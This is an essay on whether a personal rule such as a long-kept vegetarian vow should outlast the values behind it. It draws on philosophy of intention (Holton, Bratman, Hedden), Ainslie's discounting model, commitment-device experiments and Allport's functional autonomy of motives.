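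In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton described a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation change the first. Critics doubt that the second intention protects the first well enough. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) develops a similar objection, that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that any reasons behind the second intention will seem weak beside them.

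*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers help to someone whose judgement really has changed. A smoker who now thinks he should have one last cigarette can take his disagreement with his earlier judgement seriously. This is sensible if he was calm when he made the resolution and is now craving a cigarette. It does not help Ruth much. At 35 she is as sober and well informed as she was at 22, and her two judgements differ because she cares about different things. The disagreement may be a good reason to think carefully before she orders the steak, but it does not show that her earlier judgement was better.

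Holton's definition of weakness of will suggests that Ruth would not be weak-willed if she gave up her rule. A person is weak-willed only if she gives in to the kind of desire she meant her resolution to defeat. Ruth meant hers to defeat hunger, convenience and the smell of bacon, and none of these has changed her mind. Holton also says that revising a resolution after becoming convinced that its premise was false is not weakness, unless the conviction is a rationalisation. Losing a value is different from discovering a false premise, but it removes the resolution's purpose just as thoroughly.

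Perhaps Ruth foresaw this and resolved at 22 to abstain even if she stopped caring. Her resolution would then have been meant partly to withstand indifference. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle has a similar structure. A billionaire offers you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning if you had the intention, whether or not you later drink. By the afternoon, drinking can only hurt you, as you knew from the start.

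Holton thinks it is hard to say whether you should reconsider in this case. You have a general reason to stick to your resolutions, but you also know that this one has already served its purpose. If you do reconsider, he is sure that you should change your mind. He defends refusing to reconsider on the grounds that people who can do so are better at achieving their long-term goals. Ruth at 35 no longer has the goal her resolution was meant to serve. Holton's account can therefore explain why she doesn't ask whether to keep her rule, but if she does ask, it gives her little help in defending the answer that she should keep it.

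### Governing one's life over time

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, discusses someone who allows herself only one glass of wine at dinner because she wants to work afterwards. During dinner she wants a second glass and reconsiders. Bratman thinks there is still a presumption in favour of her policy, but a clear present preference normally overcomes it, and obeying the policy regardless would be "policy worship".

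Bratman gives two arguments that a person can have reason to follow her policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner even when she now prefers a second. The first is that she knows she will regret the second glass and will be glad if she refuses it. The second is that she prefers the second glass only for this evening, and still prefers a life of one-glass dinners to a life of two-glass dinners. On Bratman's view, valuing something usually means having a policy of counting it as a reason when one deliberates. Such policies give a person's life coherence over time, so they have a stronger claim to represent what she really stands for than a wish for wine just this once.

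Neither argument works for Ruth at 35. She has no reason to expect regret, unless she thinks her concern for animals may return. And her new attitude is as general as the old one, since she doesn't count animal suffering as a reason at any meal. If valuing is a kind of policy, as Bratman says, she has already given up the policy her rule was meant to serve.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, offers a further reason to follow through on a plan. He borrows a case from Sartre in which a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and thinks neither loyalty outweighs the other. Suppose he decides to stay, but later changes his mind and goes to fight. Each decision fits something he cares about, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck to his first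 decision, because his choices do not connect with each other.

A plan connects a person's earlier and later selves much as a shared project connects people who act together. Each generation of cathedral builders counts on the next to continue the work, and the next takes up the plans it inherits. Similarly, a person who makes a plan expects to carry it out later, and when the time comes she sees herself as completing what she began. If she also cares about governing her own life over time, that concern can tip the balance towards keeping her plan. Bratman uses it to explain how someone tempted to drink heavily at a party can stick to one glass without going against herself.

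If Ruth, at 35, finds the case for eating meat about as strong as the case against it, and she cares about continuity in her life, this gives her a reason to keep the rule. But Bratman accepts that other concerns can outweigh continuity. He also does not want it to favour drinking Kavka's toxin, so he adds that following through must fit how the person will later look back on it, and she would regret drinking the toxin. Ruth would have to ask whether, at 50, she will be glad of fifteen more years without steak. If she has decisively rejected her old plan, Bratman agrees that keeping to it is no longer a way of governing herself.

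Ruth may also keep a larger plan after dropping the rule that served it. Bratman's example is a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still wants the degree. If Ruth gave up meat as part of a plan to live considerately, she could drop the rule and still pursue that plan by looking after her neighbours.

### Whether past decisions matter at all

Some philosophers think Bratman still gives the past too much weight. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that what it is rational for someone to do depends only on her state of mind at the time. Her earlier attitudes have no special authority and should affect her in the same way other people's do, for instance as evidence. Imagine that Ruth has a twin with exactly the same thoughts and feelings, who wrongly remembers having decided at 22 not to eat meat. On Hedden's view, the same choices are rational for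 both women, although only Ruth made the decision.

Sartre's young man is the obvious case against this. If he changed his mind every week, he would be no use to his mother or the Free French, yet he could defend each decision at the time he made it. Hedden can reply that the young man's conduct is unfortunate but that he is not irrational at any moment. The young man may also have a good present reason to stop switching, because he can see that he will achieve nothing otherwise.

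Ruth's case hardly depends on whether Bratman or Hedden is right. Bratman holds that an old plan has force only if the person now cares about governing her life over time. Hedden could accept that someone with this concern has a reason to keep her plans, since the concern is part of her present state of mind. They disagree about whether switching back and forth is a failing in itself, but they agree that a decision from thirteen years ago cannot outweigh everything Ruth cares about now.

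John Broome, who raised the difficulty about the young man, takes a position between theirs. He thinks an intention places a demand on the person who formed it, but only until she repudiates it. Ruth would be at fault if she ordered the steak while still intending not to eat meat, but not in this way if she gave up the intention first. Edward Hinchman, in *Trust and Diachronic Agency* (2003), compares acting on an old intention to trusting someone's advice. Acting on the intention is reasonable as long as the person can trust the self who formed it. This account fits the theatregoer, who can assume he chose sensibly the day before. But Ruth may think her younger self was honest and careful and still not trust her about what matters.

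### Experiments on sticking to a goal

Psychologists have tested whether people stick to a goal merely because they have chosen it. Eleanor Holton, Yael Niv and Jill O'Reilly review this work in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025). In one experiment, adults and children chose which of two goals to pursue later. Some saw the drawbacks of each goal before they chose, and others only afterwards. Those who had already chosen tended to stick to their goal when they learned the drawbacks, even though they had not yet put any work into it, so they were not persisting because of past effort.

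Eleanor Holton's own experiment, from 2024, comes closer to Ruth's case because the goals changed in value while people pursued them. Thirty volunteers in a brain scanner worked towards a goal step by step, while the experimenters kept telling them what it and the alternatives were worth. They could switch at any time but would lose their progress. As they got closer to the goal, they paid less and less attention to the alternatives, and often stayed when they should have switched. The most committed volunteers were also the worst at reporting details of the alternatives shown on the screen. The experiment also included 26 patients with brain damage. Those with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, were less committed to their goals and scored better as a result.

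But the volunteers were more likely to give up their current goal when it lost value than when an alternative gained the same amount. Eleanor Holton and colleagues suggest that people who have chosen a goal mostly stop comparing it with the alternatives but keep checking whether it is still worth pursuing. This would save effort and protect them from temptation, without trapping them in a goal that has become worthless.

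This kind of persistence therefore does not seem to outlast a large fall in the goal's value. If the volunteers are a good guide, Ruth would hardly notice the steak getting better, but she would soon notice that abstaining had become pointless. If she wanted at 22 for her rule to survive a change in her values, she would need the reverse. The comparison is loose, though, because the experimenters told the volunteers exactly what their goal was worth at every step, and Ruth has no such figure for how much she cares about pigs.

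Ruth may also be checking only whether she has kept her rule. The review applies an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick to football. People join a game for the exercise or the company, but once it starts they want to win. A concrete aim like this is easier to pursue from moment to moment than health or friendship, and people may keep pursuing it after it stops serving their original purpose. A player who only wants to win will notice at once if his team falls behind, but he may not notice that he has stopped enjoying his friends' company. Ruth could likewise be satisfied with her record every week without finding out that she no longer cares about the animals.

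## Rules kept by what is at stake, and rules enforced from outside

Ruth's ten years without meat may also matter to her as evidence that she will eat none next year. One steak would make her less sure of that, so she would risk more than one evening's abstinence by ordering it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie calls a rule a personal rule when a person keeps it because each breach would lower her confidence that she will keep it in future. Holton's resolutions work mainly while the person doesn't reconsider them, but a personal rule can survive reconsideration because the confidence she would lose gives her a reason not to break it.

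### One steak as a precedent

Ainslie's theory begins with how people value rewards they have to wait for. A reward of size A that arrives after a delay D is worth roughly

A / (1 + kD)

to someone now, where k measures her impatience. The value falls steeply over the first part of the wait and then levels off. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it can make preferences reverse. Someone may prefer the larger and later of two rewards while both are far away, then switch to the smaller one when she could have it at once.

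Suppose Ruth's friends hold a barbecue every Saturday, and k is 1 when time is measured in weeks. A steak is worth 4 to her when she eats it. Refusing it gives her satisfaction worth 10 three weeks later, when she thinks about the animals. Two weeks before a barbecue, the steak is worth 4/3, or 1.33, and refusing it is worth 10/6, or 1.67, so she intends to refuse. On the day, the steak is worth 4 and refusing it is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she eats it.

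Now suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight she will also do on the following Saturdays. She is then choosing between two series of rewards. Over n Saturdays, the steaks are worth

4 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

and refusing them is worth

10 × (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/(n + 3)).

Over five Saturdays, eating the steaks is still worth more to her than refusing them, by 9.13 to 8.85, but over six, refusing is worth more, by 9.96 to 9.80. Tonight's steak is as tempting as before, but she is now counting Saturdays far enough away that she prefers to refuse on them, and together they outweigh tonight.

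Value drift shrinks the later reward because Ruth gets less satisfaction from sparing animals as she cares less about them. The table shows what happens if the steak is still worth 4.

| Later reward | How far off a single barbecue must be before she prefers to refuse | Saturdays she must count before she refuses tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 1 week | 6 |
| 8 | More than 2 weeks | 15 |
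| 6 | More than 5 weeks | 128 |
| 5 | More than 11 weeks | About 5,360 |
| 4 or less | Never | No number is enough |

A series of 128 Saturdays lasts about two and a half years, and one of 5,360 lasts more than a century. Once the later reward is worth no more than the steak, she would not prefer to refuse on any Saturday, however distant, so counting more Saturdays cannot help.

A personal rule can therefore defeat a craving, but its strength depends entirely on the later reward. The rule can also hide how far that reward has shrunk. If Ruth counts ten years of Saturdays, she will refuse every steak while the reward falls from 10 to about 5.5, and her friends will see no change until it falls further and she starts eating steak.

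All this depends on Ruth believing that her choice tonight will determine what she does on later Saturdays. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that tested whether people reason this way. The experimenters first found two sums of money for each participant such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger in six days, but preferred the larger in 16 days to the smaller in ten. Participants then learned that they would face the same choice again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and could choose differently each time. This alone led 33 per cent to choose to wait for the larger sum in the first choice. When the experimenters added that the first choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46 per cent waited, though the sample was too small to show that the hint had made a difference. When people had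 to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent waited.

So most people preferred waiting when they could choose for the whole series at once, but far fewer treated today's choice as deciding the rest. Ruth may likewise be glad to abstain for the next two years and still think that one steak tonight would change nothing.

### Why one lapse would matter

Ainslie explains the link by saying that a person does not know what she will choose next month, and that her best evidence is what she has chosen before. Bénabou and Tirole turn this into a model of self-reputation, meaning a person's opinion of her own willpower.

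Suppose a man wants to drink less over a weekend. Each morning he can start drinking at once or try to abstain. If he tries, a craving comes in the afternoon, and he either holds out or gives in. He learns whether his will is strong or weak only during the craving, and later he remembers what he did but not how strong the craving felt. If he remembers on Sunday that he gave in on Saturday, he concludes that he is probably weak and does not try to abstain.

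In the model, trying and failing is still better than not trying, because he drinks less that way. A lapse on Saturday can therefore cost him something on Sunday. Leaving aside ordinary discounting between the two days, a weak-willed man who is fairly confident to begin with holds out on Saturday if

c/β ≤ (B − b) + λS.

Here c is the real cost of resisting, and β is his strength of will, a number below 1 that makes the cost feel larger than it is. B − b is what he gains by holding out instead of giving in. S is what he would lose by not trying on Sunday, and λ is the chance he will remember the lapse. Suppose resisting feels like a cost of 5, holding out gains him 4, and S is 1.5. He would drink if only Saturday mattered, but with Sunday also at stake, he holds out if λ is at least two thirds.

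This explains why keeping a record of lapses can help, as behaviour therapists have often observed in their patients. It also suggests an advantage of a blunt rule like "no meat". Ruth would find it hard to forget eating a steak, whereas someone who has resolved to eat "less meat" may never notice breaking that resolution.

But if Ruth stops caring about animals, both terms on the right of the formula shrink. She gains less from abstaining tonight and less from being able to trust herself to abstain next week, because self-reputation protects her ability to do something she no longer wants to do.

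But her reputation may cover more than meat. Suppose Ruth also has rules about saving and drinking, and still cares about both. If she sees eating a steak as a sign that her will is weak in general, then S includes her savings and her sobriety, and she has a reason to refuse the steak that has nothing to do with animals. She could tell herself that she ate it because her values had changed, which shows nothing about her willpower, but this protects her confidence only if she keeps believing it.

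### When rules turn rigid

Ainslie warned that personal rules can become too strict, because a person who treats every choice as a precedent cannot easily make a sensible exception. Bénabou and Tirole show how this happens when the drawbacks of resisting vary and are sometimes large for a good reason, as when a host has made a special dessert. The best rule would usually allow an exception in such cases, and a person can keep such a rule if she is confident of her will and can later tell good excuses from invented ones. If she cannot tell them apart, she can excuse any lapse afterwards, so the flexible rule breaks down. She may then lose some of her self-control, or she may refuse even when refusing does her more harm than good, for fear of looking weak to herself.

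They think misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may be in this position. In their model, such compulsion is more likely when people have little confidence in their willpower and when excuses are hard to check.

Some evidence suggests that people know their own rules can be too strict. Kivetz and Simonson offered people a choice of lottery prizes, some of them real. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. They could have used the cash to buy the luxury or something they liked better, but they said they would have spent it on things like rent. When the choice was between cash and credit towards grocery bills, 92 per cent took the cash.

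The model suggests an odd way for a rule to outlast the values behind it, although it was not built to deal with lost values. A tempted person might tell herself "I don't care about animals any more", and a year later Ruth could not check whether it had been true. If she has little confidence in her will, she may go on refusing meat for years after her concern has gone, because she cannot trust her own report that she stopped caring and fears that eating a steak would be a sign of weakness.

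Stakes that exist only in a person's own mind may not be strong enough to make most people keep a rule. Bréban and Jaffro (2025), in *Rules Within or Without?*, find this doubt in Adam Smith, whom economists often cite as an early theorist of personal rules. Smith thought distant pleasures move people too little to offset a present temptation, and that only another present feeling can. On this reading, that feeling is for most people reverence for a rule they believe comes from outside themselves, often from God, and a promise to oneself does not inspire it. A third of Kirby and Guastello's participants still waited without such reverence, but the delays and sums of money were small.

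If Smith is right, the origin of Ruth's rule matters. Someone who gave up meat because her religion forbade it might still revere the rule after she stopped pitying animals, since her reverence never depended on pity. But Ruth remembers making up her rule one evening when she was 22.

### Gandhi's pills

So far Ruth's concern has faded by itself. It might also fade because of the exceptions she makes, for example if a year of eating meat with her husband's family made her mind it less. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a similar case in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives, and a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is hardly dangerous, but then he gets the same offer again.

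Suppose that at every stage Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points less reluctant to murder, but no more. At 100 he plans to take five pills and stop at 95. Once he reaches 95, however, he finds 90 acceptable, so he takes a sixth pill and plans to stop at 90. At 90 he plans to stop at 85. Each plan is sensible when he makes it, but by the time he is due to stop, his values have changed and he carries on. After a hundred pills he has a hundred million dollars and no objection to murder.

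He could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but then he would give up five million dollars he could have had at almost no risk. Alexander suggests he choose a stopping line in advance, such as five pills. The line should be a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion. Here, Gandhi's successive selves have to settle on it.

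Without the line, the man at 95 compares 95 with 90. With it, if he thinks that no later line will hold once he has crossed this one, he has to compare 95 with zero, which he still dreads. Alexander applies the same reasoning to computer games. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth having, and they still do at 12:10. But if midnight is the only bedtime he is likely to respect, he is choosing between stopping at midnight and playing until dawn.

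The man at 95 has a motive to believe that a new line at 90 would work just as well. An obvious line is easier to defend against this thought than an arbitrary one, which is why midnight works better than 12:10. "No meat" is an obvious line too. If Ruth changes it to "no meat except at my mother-in-law's", she will find it harder to explain why her own mother's roast shouldn't also be an exception.

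A stopping line also has to take effect early. The man at 95 respects it because he still has most of his reluctance and is afraid of losing the rest. A man who woke up one morning at 10 would have little to fear from falling to zero. Ruth's line can keep small exceptions from wearing away her concern, but if the concern has already gone by 35, she has no reason to fear crossing the line.

### What a penalty has to threaten

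Gandhi might swear an oath to stop at five pills. If he does not trust himself to keep it, Alexander suggests he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth.

The oath depends on Gandhi's character, which the pills are changing. If he keeps oaths out of the same goodness that makes him peaceful, each pill also weakens the oath. It might still hold if his respect for oaths is separate, since the pills affect only his reluctance to kill. He can be more confident about the possessions, because the pills won't make him want them less.

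The general condition is that a penalty must fall on something the later self will still value. It must also be large enough. In symbols, it deters her if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that someone will actually impose the penalty, L is how much she would mind it, and G is what she gains by breaking the rule. The earlier self chooses the penalty, but the later self's values determine L and G.

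G is easy to underestimate when the penalty falls only once but the gain repeats. The man at 95 expects to take five more pills, so he stands to gain five million dollars by crossing the line. Losing possessions worth two million to him would outweigh the gain from one pill but would not stop him. Suppose that at 35 Ruth would pay £5 to have steak instead of lentils once a week. She would need a fine for every breach to keep her from ordering steak. A single fine of £500 costs her only as much as she gains in 100 weeks, so if she expects to eat steak for the next twenty years, she should pay the fine and order it.

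The same penalty can also weigh differently on a Ruth who is tempted and a Ruth who has stopped caring.

| Penalty for eating meat | Ruth at 22, tempted | Ruth at 35, no longer concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt about the animals | Minds it a great deal | Does not feel it |
| £500 to a lobby group for pig farmers | Minds losing the money and hates where it goes | Minds losing the money |
| £500 to an animal charity | Minds less, because the money does some good | Minds losing all of it |
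| Disapproval from vegetarian friends | Minds it | Minds it if they are still her friends |

A payment to a cause she hates is therefore a good penalty against temptation, but the hatred adds nothing once her values have changed. A payment to a cause she loves at 22 is a poor penalty at that age but a better one at 35.

### A contract to stop smoking

A commitment device is an arrangement that prevents or penalises breaking a rule later. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one with 2,000 smokers on Mindanao in the Philippines. A local bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. At the end, customers were due to take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned a customer's savings if they passed and gave the money to charity if they failed or did not turn up.

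Only 83 people signed, or 11 per cent. They had to put in at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and a collector visited most of them weekly to take further deposits. The average balance reached about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as these smokers spent on cigarettes in six months. Even so, 66 per cent of those who signed failed the test.

Six months later, when nobody had any savings at stake, the bank tested everyone again at a day or two's notice. People who had received the offer were still 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, of whom 8.9 to 14.7 per cent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people whom the bank could not find or who refused the test.

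The contract itself probably explains only part of the effect. In the largest of the trial's three waves, 515 people received the offer and 59 of them passed the later test. If everyone without a test result was still smoking, about 44 would have passed at the comparison group's rate. The offer therefore seems to have produced about 15 extra quitters, but only nine of the 59 had signed a contract, so the other six or more must be due to chance or to the offer itself. Giné and colleagues suggest that just knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more desirable or more feasible. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* points out that either the money or the frequent contact with collectors could have helped those who signed.

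These smokers were also fighting temptation, and most of them had not changed their minds about smoking. Before the trial, 72 per cent of the smokers wanted to stop at some time, though only about 18 per cent wanted to stop immediately. Those who signed were keener to stop than the rest. Signers who went on to pass made 21 deposits on average, while those who failed made seven. Halfway through, only about one in ten of those who failed was still paying in. These deposits suggest that people who are giving up on a rule will not keep adding to the penalty for breaking it, so a contract meant to outlast Ruth's concern would have to take the money at the start.

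The lasting effect is some evidence against a warning from Bénabou and Tirole. In their model, a person who is forced to behave well learns nothing about her own will. When the force stops, she may not try, though she would have if she had built up some confidence beforehand. But the smokers' contract did not force anyone to stop, and those who did stop could see that most others had found it hard. Giné and colleagues think a temporary commitment can help people form good habits. But a penalty so large that Ruth never dared to test herself might leave her less prepared for when it expired.

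### Irrevocable gifts and third parties

Some devices work even if the later self fears no consequences. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, compares two ways for an altruist to set money aside until she has decided where to give it. She can keep it in a savings account, or put it into a donor-advised fund, from which she can recommend grants to charities but cannot take the money back. The two are about equally good if values rarely drift, but if they often do, she is more likely to spend the savings on herself.

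Suppose Ruth sets aside £10,000 for ten years, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that she stops caring about giving. The chance that she still cares at the end is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, so on average about £7,400 of the savings will reach charity, ignoring interest. If she puts the money in the fund instead, all of it except the fees will reach charity, even if she is annoyed about this at 35.

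However, the fund ensures only that some charity gets the money, and she could later recommend an opera house instead of an animal shelter. If she wants animals to benefit whatever happens, she has to give the money to an animal charity now and lose the chance to find a better one. She also can't give away money she hasn't earned. She can ask her employer to send a tenth of her salary to charity before it reaches her, but at 35 she can cancel the arrangement. Nor can a gift replace thirteen years of avoiding meat. A rule about her future conduct needs a penalty, and usually someone else to impose it.

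Whoever enforces the rule needs something to check. The bank could test urine, and a friend could see whether Ruth was eating meat, but nobody can inspect her values. If she stood to lose money for no longer caring, she could say that she still cared. The penalty therefore has to depend on what she does, so it is the same whether she has learned that her abstention is useless or has merely stopped caring. She could let the friend waive it if she gives a good argument, but then she would have a reason to come up with one even if she didn't believe it.

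The friend also has to want to enforce the rule years later, when Ruth is asking him not to. By then he may have lost interest in animals too, or he may decide that his loyalty is to the Ruth he knows now. A charity that stood to receive the money would have a stronger motive to insist.

According to a discussion of Schelling's work in Partisan Review (1984), he observed that the law generally refuses to help people control their later selves. An overeater cannot have himself locked up on a "fat farm" against his later will, and an agreement to die after a certain degree of mental decline does not bind a person who then pleads to live. Ruth could make a valid gift today, but no court will enforce her earlier request to be stopped from eating steak.

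Many altruists announce a pledge to their friends and the public so that they would be embarrassed to abandon it. This can work even after their values change, since someone who has stopped caring about animals may still care what people think of her. But it works only while she cares about the opinion of people who know about the pledge, and she could stop caring if she moved to a new city.

### Whether the devices only hurt the later self

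In an online discussion of stopping lines, one critic objected that they protect what a person's present values recommend, not the values themselves. If Ruth stops caring, a penalty will not make her care again. She will either do something she sees no point in or be penalized for refusing. The critic added that people who rely on such devices may believe they have dealt with value drift and stop looking for something that would prevent it.

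A defender replied that following a rule strengthens the values behind it and ignoring it weakens them, because people develop virtues by acting on them repeatedly. The critic accepted that this happens to some extent, but thought that where people need discipline, the conflict between what they want and what they do is the larger effect. If the rule had sustained Ruth's concern, she would not need a penalty to make her follow it. The critic conceded that the objection is weaker if preventing drift matters much more than sparing someone the distress of coercion.

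Which of them is right depends on why her values change. Gandhi's line prevents the change in his values, because the pills cause it and the line stops him taking them. If Ruth would come to care less through making exceptions, a penalty that stops the exceptions protects her concern as well as her behaviour. If her concern would fade anyway, perhaps because she has got used to reading about factory farms, the penalty matters only after it has faded, and then preserves only her behaviour.

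However, Ruth at 22 may have wanted to preserve her behaviour. She wanted fewer animals to suffer, and her abstaining helps them just as much when she resents it. On that view, a device that works helps the animals even though it burdens her, leaving aside whether she was entitled to impose it on her older self. The worst outcome is a penalty large enough to hurt her but too small to stop her, because she then loses the money and still eats the steak. That is roughly what happened to two thirds of the smokers who signed, although most had risked only small sums. A donor-advised fund can't fail in this way, because it leaves Ruth at 35 free to order whatever she likes, though she loses the use of some money she once set aside.

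## How an old rule acquires a new reason

At 35, Ruth may keep her rule for a reason she did not have at 22. Perhaps she has come to love cooking with beans and spices, finds the sight of raw beef disgusting, or believes that meat is bad for her heart. If so, she can keep the rule without a penalty for breaking it. Kruglanski and Szumowska would expect some goal like this behind any habit that has lasted so long, but that does not explain where the goal came from.

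### Motives that outgrow their origin

The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the best-known answer. In the 1930s many psychologists traced every adult motive to a few inborn drives. One such theory held that a philanthropist and a collector of ornaments both get their enthusiasm from the parental instinct. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops feeding on its seed. He used the term "functional autonomy" for the way people come to do for its own sake something they first did as a means to something else.

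One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who once needed high standards to keep his job and win praise. He no longer needs them, and they may even lose him money, but he still can't bring himself to do a slipshod job. A third is a student who takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in the subject for life.

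These people differ from the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Nothing in the bank prompts the banker to go sailing, but he misses it. If Ruth feels this way about vegetarian cooking, she will seek it out in a foreign city, where her canteen habit is useless.

Allport lists nine kinds of evidence, but much of it shows only that behaviour can continue, which is a weaker claim than that it has acquired a new reason. He mentions a mollusc that burrows in time with the tides and keeps up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory, but this doesn't show that the mollusc has come to value burrowing. He also describes rats whose ears an experimenter had painted with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month later the ears had healed, but the rats were still cleaning them unusually often.

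His experiments on interrupted tasks are more relevant, because they suggest that people can want to finish something merely because they have started it. A 2025 meta-analysis by Ghibellini and Meier confirmed that people tend to return to interrupted tasks, but it did not confirm that people remember such tasks better, which Allport also believed. But the wish to finish a task ends when the task does, so it could hardly sustain a rule for years.

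The banker and the workman illustrate the thesis better, but they are anecdotes and have other explanations. The banker may miss being young rather than the sea, and might hate a month on a cargo ship. The workman may want to keep his self-respect, as he always has. To establish functional autonomy, Allport would have had to show that the original motive had gone and that no other old motive had replaced it, but he doesn't show this for either man.

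William McDougall, whose theory of instincts Allport was attacking, had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. He argued that if practice turns a means into a motive, people should feel an ever stronger urge to walk and get dressed, which they practise more than almost anything else. Allport largely conceded the point. Someone learning to drive is eager to practise, but once she can drive without thinking, she does it only to get somewhere. He concluded that a skill is its own motive only until it is mastered, and that art, science and craftsmanship can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever perfects them.

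If he is right, the rules that most easily become habits are unlikely to become functionally autonomous. Ruth can master ordering lentils in a few months, and then she has nothing left to strive for. "Give to the best charity" can hardly become a habit, because the best charity keeps changing, but a person could become fascinated by the rule for the same reason. A donor who began out of pity might come to enjoy comparing charities as other people enjoy chess, and carry on after the pity has gone.

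Allport later distinguished two kinds of functional autonomy. Perseverative autonomy, according to a textbook outline from McGraw Hill, is the tendency of basic behaviours such as addictions to continue without reinforcement. The mollusc would be an example. Propriate autonomy concerns motives that belong to the self, or "proprium", which the introductory text *Gordon Allport* describes as the parts of experience that a person sees as most essential, warm and central. The workman would be an example of this second kind.

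This is an improvement, since Allport had originally treated them as evidence for the same thing. It also makes the theory harder to test, because people can be wrong about which motives are central to them. His later definition is fairly easy to meet. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote him as requiring only that the tensions behind the new motive be "not of the same kind" as the old ones. Ruth would meet that condition if she now avoided meat to protect her heart, even though she would not want to abstain for its own sake.

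### When the payments stop

One of Allport's claims is easier to check. He says industrial research found that workers speed up when employers offer special incentives, and keep working at the faster rate after the incentives end. He gives no source. Economists have since run a similar test by paying people to go to the gym and counting their visits after the payments stopped.

*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) began with 120 students at the University of Chicago. The researchers paid some of them $25 to visit the gym once, then promised half of these another $100 for eight more visits in four weeks. *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2014) repeated almost the same experiment at Berkeley, with students and staff who did not exercise regularly. *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor,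 2012) studied 1,000 employees of a large American company. The researchers offered some employees $10 a visit for up to three visits a week over four weeks.

The table gives the extra visits per week compared with people who did not get the main payment. The first row uses Acland and Levy's reanalysis of the Chicago data.

| Experiment | While paid | In the next two months or so | Share of the increase that lasted |
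|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Gneezy, Chicago | 1.50 | 0.64 | 43% |
| Acland and Levy | 1.45 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Royer and colleagues, payment only | 0.56 | 0.11 | 20% |

The Chicago result is the most favourable to Allport, and Charness and Gneezy found much the same in a second experiment in San Diego. This time everyone received $175, so the money could not explain any difference between the groups. Students who had to make eight gym visits in a month went from 0.52 visits a week beforehand to 1.46 in the 13 weeks afterwards, while the control group went from 0.81 to 1.10.

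But even the Chicago students lost more than half of the increase, and the other results are weaker. After a four-week winter break, Acland and Levy's paid group was making only about 0.1 more visits a week than the control group, which could easily be chance. Their earlier figure of 0.19 is also doubtful. März showed in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* (2019) that Acland and Levy had misreported their statistical estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm any lasting effect. Royer and colleagues found no significant effect of payment alone between weeks 14 and 52, although employees who had not previously belonged to the gym kept about a quarter of their increase.

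Larger collections of evidence show the same pattern. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports a test of 54 four-week programmes to encourage gym visits. While they ran, 45 per cent clearly increased visits, but only 8 per cent had a measurable effect afterwards. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* cites a meta-analysis in which 4 of 18 studies found a benefit after the programme ended.

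So Allport's claim is wrong as a general rule, at least for incentives that last a few weeks. Behavior may persist better after longer ones. In *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity*, Spilsbury, Wilk and colleagues (2023) followed 584,760 people who had been earning rewards for more than a year. Activity fell only modestly when the rewards were withdrawn, but this was a natural experiment without random assignment.

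Royer and colleagues also found a way to make the effect last. When the payments ended, they invited about half of the paid employees to stake their own money on going to the gym at least once a fortnight for two months. Only 12 per cent accepted, but over the rest of the year the whole group offered this contract went about 25 per cent more often than the control group. In the version published in 2015, they report that the difference was still detectable several years later. They don't know why, but the contract may have kept people exercising long enough to form a habit, or the offer may have given some of them the idea of making similar bargains with themselves.

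Averages can also hide a few people who changed a lot. Acland and Levy's paid participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that went to the gym no more often than before and another that made 1 to 1.5 more visits a week. Some of the second group may have found that they liked the gym more than they expected, or made friends there. Those would be new reasons to go, although Acland and Levy point out that a friendship should last through a four-week holiday.

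Anyone who stopped going to the gym when the payments ended still had the usual reasons to exercise, such as health. Ruth may have no other reason to keep her rule when she stops caring about animals. But she will have had thirteen years to find one, compared with a month for the gym-goers.

### Inferring a motive from what one does

A person may also acquire a reason by trying to explain her own behaviour. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that when people's feelings are weak or unclear, they infer their attitudes from what they do, much as an onlooker would. Ruth at 35 might notice that she has refused meat for years although nobody makes her, suppose that she must care about this, and so begin to care a little.

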